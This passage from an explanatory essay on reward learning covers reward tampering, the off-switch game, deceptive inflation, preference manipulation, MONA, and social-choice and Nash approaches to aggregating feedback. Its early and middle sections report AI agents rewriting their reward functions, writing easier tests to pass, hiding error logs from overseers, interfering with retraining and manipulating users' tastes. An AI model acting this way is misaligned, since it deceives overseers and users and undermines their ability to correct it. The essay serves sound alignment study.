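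The argument therefore also requires that the agent lose little by running the test and not dismiss the button explanation from the start. An agent that has only seen chessboards might well dismiss it, because a world of chess games is much simpler than one that contains a computer, a programmer and a reward register. An agent that works in offices and on the internet already has to model such things.

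### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Turner rejects the first premise, arguing that reward reinforces behaviour but does not necessarily become the agent's goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* also proposes testing whether an agent is a reward optimiser by checking whether it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

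Suppose Turner's trash-collecting robot discovers the button that delivers its reward. Pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less trash. That outcome is bad by the robot's current goals, so it leaves the button alone. Evolution similarly selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser, would tamper with its reward, but thinks this has little bearing on agents produced by training.

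Turner acknowledges that the essay does not analyse what happens when the policy starts as a pretrained language model. This gap is important because a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about them, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning. Some tasks also favour such reasoning. For example, an agent with fifty attempts at an unfamiliar video game does best if it forms hypotheses about what earns points and tests them.

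Even if Turner is right about the first premise, the overseer's control is not secure, because an agent might still intervene to protect its values. Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* points out that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward to match their values. An agent like this would leave the reward button alone but might interfere with retraining, much as the robot in the table avoids the overseer. Turner's essay quotes a similar remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want to control the button to keep its values from changing.

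We can't tell which motive an agent has from its good behaviour in training. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, we have the same reason to expect reward-seekers as to expect agents with a patchwork of learned habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of them can behave in ways that training rewards.

### What the experiments show

One way to test for reward-seeking is to change what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* does this by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faces a task that it can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

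| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

During training, the model's choice came to depend much more on what the grader rewards than on what the company's leaders want. In a separate test on coding style, an open-weight model trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

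This is good evidence against assuming that language models never aim at reward, but it doesn't establish the first premise. The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and the method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. The models also didn't face Turner's choice between reward and a completed task, because the grader rewarded completing the task.

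Direct tampering by language models has been rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new environment, some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated it. According to the review, the main uncertainty is whether models would tamper with their reward under natural conditions.

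Tampering was far more common among small agents with an easy way to do it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for keeping internal needs satisfied, and an easy action reset those needs. In one condition, 19 of 20 agents learned to use the reset and only 3 solved the task. All 20 solved it in a comparison condition and in two others, so the design of the reward and the environment matters a great deal. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), notes that solving the task was the optimal behaviour under that reward, so the agents that used the reset were not maximising reward. They had presumably found an easy source of reward early, and training reinforced it before they found anything better.

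This fits Turner's account of how reward works, and Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. But it also shows that tampering doesn't require the first or the fourth premise. The follow-up used a computer search, rather than hand design, to find a better reward function. When the researchers added a free reset action that was absent during the search, agents trained on the resulting reward did worse than agents trained on the task alone.

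### Keeping the reward uncertain

The third objective in the decision table was to maximise what the overseer wants. The agent doesn't know what that is, so it has to treat everything it observes, including its reward, as evidence. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx contrasts this with a standard Markov decision process, where the agent learns from reward and also tries to maximise it. Under the third objective, the agent only learns from reward.

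Dewey's proposal, the value learner, keeps a probability distribution over utility functions. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, it scores each possible future history $h$ using the utility functions that would be likely if that future came to pass:

$$\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

In the essay's example, a drone can take your sandwich to your office or your home. Suppose it thinks you are equally likely to want either, and the office is easier to reach. If the message "office" settled the question by definition, the drone would gain by tricking you into sending it. But the trick achieves nothing if the drone treats the message only as evidence, because a message it would have received whichever place you wanted leaves the probability at 50%. More generally, when an agent updates correctly, the average of its possible later estimates equals its present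 estimate. The agent can therefore expect to become better informed, but it can't expect to move its estimate in a direction it chooses.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a two-player game they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, the robot's only incentive to influence the person's feedback is to make it more informative. In the example with rocks and diamonds, a robot that knows it can trust the overseer goes to the overseer first.

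### When the robot lets itself be switched off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same researchers asked whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, $U$, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who always decides correctly permits the plan only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. This is never less than the value of acting, $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or of switching off. If the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

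The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot believes with probability $p$ that the plan is worth 10 and otherwise that it is worth −10, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p-e)$. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is better than acting only when $p < 0.9$.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Better choice |
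|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | Act |

A robot that favours its plan should wait only if $e < 1-p$, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The robot therefore defers less as it learns. In a comment on Ward's *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (2022), Rohin Shah similarly asked whether uncertainty is at best a temporary solution, since an agent that has learned all it can about the reward may then start to manipulate the person.

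If the robot is right 99% of the time, ignoring a less reliable person does no harm by the person's own standards. The serious problem arises when the robot is confident and wrong. Its estimate depends on a prior over rewards and on an assumed link between what people want and what they do. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this link from data within the model, because it never observes the true reward, so a designer has to supply it. Designers usually assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This doesn't describe someone the robot has deceived or frightened, and it leads the robot to misread someone who buys a gym membership and stays at home. If the designer's prior gives the true reward zero probability, the robot can't learn it from any amount of evidence. The robot may then become certain of a false reward and treat the person's attempt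 to switch it off as a mistake.

An incentive to gather information can also be harmful, since a robot might interrogate someone against their will. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent maximises the reward function it *would* have received if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the overseer and standing still. The agent's actual actions can't change that reward function. But the agent may then ignore a real correction that the overseer would not have made in the imagined case.

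### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An agent can also mislead an overseer by changing only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of an agent that installs software while the overseer reads the log. The agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with visible errors is worth 0, and a failure with hidden errors is worth −1 because it is harder to fix. The overseer believes from experience that 80% of installations with error-free logs are successful.

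| Result | True value | Value the overseer infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with visible errors | 0 | 0 |
| Failure with hidden errors | −1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8 |

Training on this overseer's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors. The overseer is reasoning sensibly from past logs, but once the agent hides every error, a clean log is no longer evidence that nothing went wrong. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation, because it makes the overseer think the outcome is better than it is. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent gives up something of real value to make its good work visible, such as by producing a long log for a user who wanted a short one. Lang and colleagues proved that if the policy that looks best to such an overseer is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with an optimal policy.

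If a program had an accurate model of what the overseer could see and what they would conclude from it, it could correct for some of this. Even then, several reward functions may fit the overseer's choices, just as comparisons based on partial return can fail to determine a single reward function.

### Preferences that change under the agent's influence

All three objectives in the decision table assume that what the overseer wants stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. One of its cases is a recommender system that can draw a user into conspiracy theories. Suppose the user now gets 2 units of satisfaction a day from ordinary news and −3 from conspiracy videos, but after ten days of conspiracy videos would get 5 a day from them.

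| Over 100 days | Ordinary news | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Each day rated by the user's preferences on that day | 200 | −30 + 450 = 420 |
| Every day rated by the user's original preferences | 200 | −300 |

A system that maximises the user's ratings as they come in will show the videos, and after ten days the user will sincerely approve. Learning the user's reward more accurately doesn't help, because each row is accurate about the preferences it uses.

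Relying on the original preferences prevents this manipulation, but it would also stop a music service from helping someone acquire a taste for opera. Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree has a similar drawback. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the objective and found that each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the agent too cautious.

Sometimes the person wants to be influenced. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes an AI agent that helps a person reach a goal by changing how the person makes decisions. It can raise the person's discount factor, perhaps by guiding them through imagining the future, or add a reward such as a badge. This could help the gym-goer. Exercise gives a reward of −16 now and 30 one step later, so it is worth −1 to someone with a discount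 factor of 0.5 and 2 to someone with 0.6. The AI agent gains reward if the person reaches the goal and loses some if the person gives up. This case differs from the conspiracy videos only if the person would endorse the change beforehand, which the AI agent's reward doesn't measure.

### Shortening the horizon

The fourth premise of the argument for intervention depends on the agent's horizon, so the discount factor offers some protection. Suppose a robot earns 0.8 per step by doing its task. To take control of its reward, it would have to spend 20 steps earning nothing. It would then earn 1 per step for ever with probability 90%, and otherwise someone would switch it off. Tampering pays if

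$$\frac{0.9\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.8}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.994. A robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ keeps working, and one with $\gamma = 0.999$ tampers.

However, a discount factor that deters tampering can also deter good investments. If 20 steps of repairs were certain to raise the robot's honest earnings to 0.9 per step, the repairs would have the same value to the robot as the tampering, so the robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ would refuse them.

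Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to keep the benefit and reduce this drawback in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, which amounts to $\gamma = 0$ between steps. That reward includes approval from an overseer who does think ahead. A robot trained this way would do the repairs because the overseer can see their value, but it would get no immediate reward for a step towards tampering unless the overseer approved of that step. Knox and Stone's TAMER had used a similar arrangement in 2009 to make learning easier.

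In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it received a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easier tests, because they led to reward on the next step. With *MONA*, the later reward had no effect on how the model wrote tests, so it did not learn to make them easier. In another experiment, an agent on a grid could block a camera to collect reward for pushing more boxes than its designer wanted. The agent learned to do this under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under *MONA*.

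The approval has to come from the overseer's own forecast. If the overseer waits to see the results and approves whatever led to good ones, the agent again has a reason to arrange results that look good. But relying on forecasts is open to Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement. An overseer who had to approve each of AlphaZero's moves in advance would have limited it to roughly the overseer's own understanding of chess.

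A short horizon also does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. The agent that hides installation errors needs only one command to do so. A recommender that maximises only the next click has no incentive to change a user's tastes over months, but it still has an incentive to show clickbait. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe the choice of horizon as a partial remedy.

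## Preferences that no single reward function expresses

Even overseers whom the agent can't influence may give answers that no reward function fits. Suppose three overseers rank a chatbot's replies A, B and C as follows.

| Overseer | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Each overseer's ranking is transitive, but the group's majority preferences are not, because two-thirds of the overseers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

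A Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. Each reply wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other two and one-third with the other, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The average loss is then 0.69 per answer, the same as for guessing, and more answers of the same kind don't reduce it. A model that predicted the true percentages would reach 0.64. Under the objective with a KL penalty, equal rewards leave the reference policy unchanged. If the reference policy gives reply A 90% of the time, the trained model will too, although most overseers prefer C to A.

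### Four reasons why answers don't fit

Answers can fail to fit a reward function for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

- One person may be inconsistent. An overseer who judges by accuracy in one comparison, clarity in the next and brevity in a third could produce the same cycle alone. Repeating the questions averages out random slips but not a systematic habit like this.
- People may disagree, as in the table. Judging more carefully doesn't help, because nobody has made a mistake.
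- The data may lack some context. The three rankings could belong to one person who wants A at work, B in a hurry and C when studying. If the prompt mentioned the occasion, the cycle would disappear.
- A person may be unable to rank two values. If someone torn between two careers picks each half the time, whether or not one comes with an extra ten dollars, a Bradley–Terry model has to give that career the same score with and without the money. Yet the person always prefers to have the money.

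*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the first three as cases of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. An overseer's identity is hidden context if the program pools everyone's answers anonymously.

### What a pooled reward computes

When context is hidden, the fitted reward has a simple meaning. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of answers that favour reply $y$ over reply $z$, and suppose the data cover all pairs of $n$ replies equally. At the best fit, a small change in any one score can't reduce the loss. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show, this requires that for every reply $y$,

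$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_z \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z P(y \succ z),$$

where a reply ties with itself. The right-hand side is the reply's average success against all candidates, called its Borda count after a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every reply. The learned reward therefore ranks replies by their Borda counts.

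The reply with the highest Borda count may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of overseers rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B.

| Reply | Success against the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

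Most overseers prefer A to either B or a paraphrase of B, but B gets the highest reward because it always beats the paraphrase. If the data had included only A and B, A would have come first. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in the data depends much more on how developers sample replies than on what people want.

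Overseers can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A with the highest average.

A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As a numerical example, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that mentions the grant half the time, the trained model mentions it about 6% of the time.

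No analysis of these comparisons could fix this, because everyone would give the same answers if the grant were worth only 2 to low-income students, even though mentioning it would then be worth −0.4 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. They assume that each person reliably chooses the option they prefer, so there are no mistakes whose frequency could reveal the strength of a preference. The fitted reward does rank options by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option.

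Giving strong preferences less weight isn't always bad, since a system that catered to the most extreme users could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda counts favour widely acceptable replies, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context. Their program learns a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and the distribution stays wide where overseers' judgments conflict for reasons the program can't see. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some overseers judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the program's input explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without marking which was which.

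They also compared safe replies with harmful ones that a chatbot had given in response to tricks known as jailbreaks. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of cases. Another version of the method cut this to 13% by scoring each reply near the bottom of its learned distribution, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These figures describe how the reward models rank replies, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

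### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reward altogether. They train a preference model that takes two replies and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Since it doesn't give each reply a score of its own, it can represent a cycle. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a reply from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The objective is

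$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Learning from preferences can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins if the person prefers that player's reply. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. A policy that guarantees winning at least half the time is a Nash equilibrium strategy, and no other policy beats it on average.

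To solve the game for the cycle, suppose a policy gives replies A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its chances of winning against an opponent that always gives the same reply are

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{c-b}{6} \text{ against A}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-c}{6} \text{ against B}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \tfrac{b-a}{6} \text{ against C}.$$

These three chances always add up to 3/2, so unless all of them are one half, at least one is below one half. Only a policy that gives each reply a third of the time makes all three equal to one half. A policy that always gives A loses to C two-thirds of the time.

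The Nash policy is also stable. Suppose that of 100 overseers, 34 hold the first ranking in the cycle and 33 hold each of the others. Reply A then has a slightly higher Borda count than B or C, so a policy that maximises the learned reward without a penalty always gives A. If one overseer switches from the first ranking to the second, that policy always gives B instead. The Nash policy barely changes, from giving A 34%, B 32% and C 34% of the time to giving them 34%, 34% and 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

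That is true of cycles but not of disagreement in general. In the 60/40 example, the Nash policy always gives A, which 40% of the overseers like least. It also never mentions the Pell Grant, because 80% of users prefer a reply without it. Its advantages over a pooled reward are that adding a paraphrase of B doesn't change the result, and that an accurate preference model doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared in the data.

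A program that always switched to the reply that beats its current one would never reach the equilibrium, because it would cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead improves the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. With a KL penalty on both players, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and they prove that the policy's KL divergence from it shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates.

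Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-trained model's summaries to those of a model trained on a learned reward about 60% of the time. They caution against treating this as a fair comparison, because the two methods relied on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simpler methods that train a model against itself, and adds a step that stabilises the training.

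### Optimal policies without a reward

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) also drops the reward but keeps a ranking. Its Direct Preference Process combines an environment, a fixed number of steps and a preference relation over probability distributions of trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better distribution.

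They prove that an optimal policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same C in the same proportions keeps B at least as good. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom because mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie, though it can't reverse it. The theorem doesn't need the continuity axiom.

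An owner might tolerate no risk of a broken vase. Among safe plans, the owner wants as many cans as possible, and among risky ones cares only about the size of the risk. A safe plan that brings five cans is then better than one that brings three. But if a coin toss decides whether to replace the chosen plan with a run that is certain to break a vase, both choices carry a 50% risk, so the owner is indifferent between them. This violates independence, so no reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the whole history. The goal is still consistent, so it has an optimal policy.

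The agent can find that policy by working backwards. For each history with one step left, it picks the action that leads to the best distribution of trajectories. It then does the same for histories with two steps left, taking the later choices as given, and continues back to the first step. This is the Bellman equation with comparisons in place of numbers. This method works because, under consistency, replacing a possible future with a better one never makes the whole gamble worse. It also handles strict priorities, such as safety first and cans second, when the number of steps is fixed and the agent remembers its history.

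It can't handle the owner who accepted a 10% risk, because mixing reversed that owner's preferences. In that example, a coin toss decided whether the robot went out. Before the toss, the best policy is to plan for eight cans, since the overall risk is only 10%. Once the robot is going out, that plan has a 20% risk and the robot should settle for five cans, so no policy is best both before and after the toss. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove with a different example that complete and transitive preferences alone don't guarantee an optimal policy.

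### Outcomes that people can't compare

This theory requires preferences to be transitive, which rules out cycles, and complete, which rules out values that can't be compared. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, drop completeness. They represent each trajectory by several utilities, such as speed and safety, and count one trajectory as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every utility. A fast, risky drive and a slow, safe one are then incomparable. With finitely many trajectories, some set of utilities always reproduces the preferences exactly, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

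A ranking of trajectories often doesn't determine which policy is better, even if all trajectories are comparable. Suppose policy A leads to the best or the middle of three trajectories with equal probability, and policy B leads to the best 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. If the trajectories are worth 4, 2 and 0, B has the higher expected value, 3.2 to 3. If they are worth 4, 2 and −2, which gives the same ranking, A has the higher expected value, 3 to 2.8.

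Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy dominates another only if it does at least as well under every utility function that fits the preferences. If the ranking is complete, a quick test is to check that, at every position in the ranking, the dominating policy is at least as likely as the other to produce a trajectory at that position or higher. Here the first policy produces the best trajectory less often than the second, but produces one of the top two more often, so neither dominates. For incomplete rankings, Drago and colleagues have no efficient test and suspect that none exists.

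They also bound the expected utility lost by replacing a utility function with the nearest sum of step-by-step rewards. If the best trajectory has utility 1, the worst has utility 0 and the squared errors over all trajectories add up to $\eta$, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$, or 0.2 when $\eta = 0.01$.

Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that overseers marked "can't tell". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as an answer to learn from, alongside "better", "worse" and "equal". The model extends Bradley–Terry by making "incomparable" more likely when the differences on separate objectives conflict. With one choice of settings, the answer is "better" 73% of the time when a trajectory is 2 units better on both speed and safety, and "incomparable" 82% of the time when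 it is 2 units better on speed but 2 worse on safety.

This makes the reward harder to fit. Swapping the two trajectories reverses both differences, but the answer should still be "incomparable". Halfway between these cases the differences are zero, and the most likely answer should be "equal". The researchers prove that no model with this behaviour has a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which would let a program reliably find the best fit. Even a perfect fit would usually leave a range of policies that balance speed and safety differently, and someone would still have to choose one.

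### Choosing the voting rule openly

Social choice theory studies ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. In its terms, anyone who pools overseers' answers is using a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to choose one. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the answers for each pair of replies with the majority's answer. This changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks replies by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote. The table shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

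| Method | 60/40 example | Cycle | Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to individual answers | B | Three-way tie | Leave it out |
| Reward fitted to majority verdicts | A | Three-way tie | Leave it out |
| Nash learning | A | Each reply a third of the time | Leave it out |
| Highest average utility | Depends on the utilities | Depends on the utilities | Mention it |

The last row requires a measure of how much each person cares, on the same scale for everyone, and comparisons don't supply one. Ratings might, though Christiano and colleagues found that people score clips less consistently than they compare them. For the Pell Grant, asking about the student's income would probably work better than any voting rule, since the chatbot can give different students different replies.

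*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) extends the argument to earlier decisions, such as whose feedback to collect and what to ask them. Social choice theory doesn't determine which rule is right, but it makes the consequences of each one easier to see and dispute. Standard results about voting also need adapting, because elections have a short list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score replies that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward with desirable properties may still produce a policy without them, because training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

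Another approach is to delay combining different people's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward for each value and represents differences between people as different weights on those rewards. This keeps their disagreements visible, but still assumes that each person can trade every value against the others at a fixed rate.

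### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the goal of satisfying preferences, however one combines them. A preference orders two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ordering. People work out their preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and sometimes those values don't yield a ranking. One example is the choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A program that records only the final choice has little basis for predicting what the person would endorse in a new situation.

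Preferences also change over time and with context. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy those preferences can therefore succeed by shaping them, as the recommender in the previous section did with conspiracy videos.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate these standards. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Judging a robot's backflip is presumably such a task.

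One reply is that using standards still requires combining people's views. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the lists of principles that developers give to AI judges, since someone has to decide what goes on the list and use discretion when two principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that agreeing on a standard is different from adding up preferences. For example, two people who want a chatbot to support opposite parties may both accept that it should support neither. But this answer only helps where people can agree on a standard.

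Developers could also keep the method of comparisons but ask overseers which reply is more honest, or which better fits an assistant's role, instead of which they prefer. A reward fitted to those answers would estimate how well a reply meets the chosen standard, and would have the same problems of identification and overoptimisation as any learned reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. Their complaint applies to the usual questions, but much less to these.

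Richer descriptions of what people value also have drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are useful because they are compact, whereas a complete list of someone's preferences would take up enormous space and give little guidance in new situations. They suggest alternatives that keep some of this compactness, including rewards with several components, like those in Drago and colleagues' work. Such a reward can show that two values conflict, but not why a person settled the conflict differently on different days.
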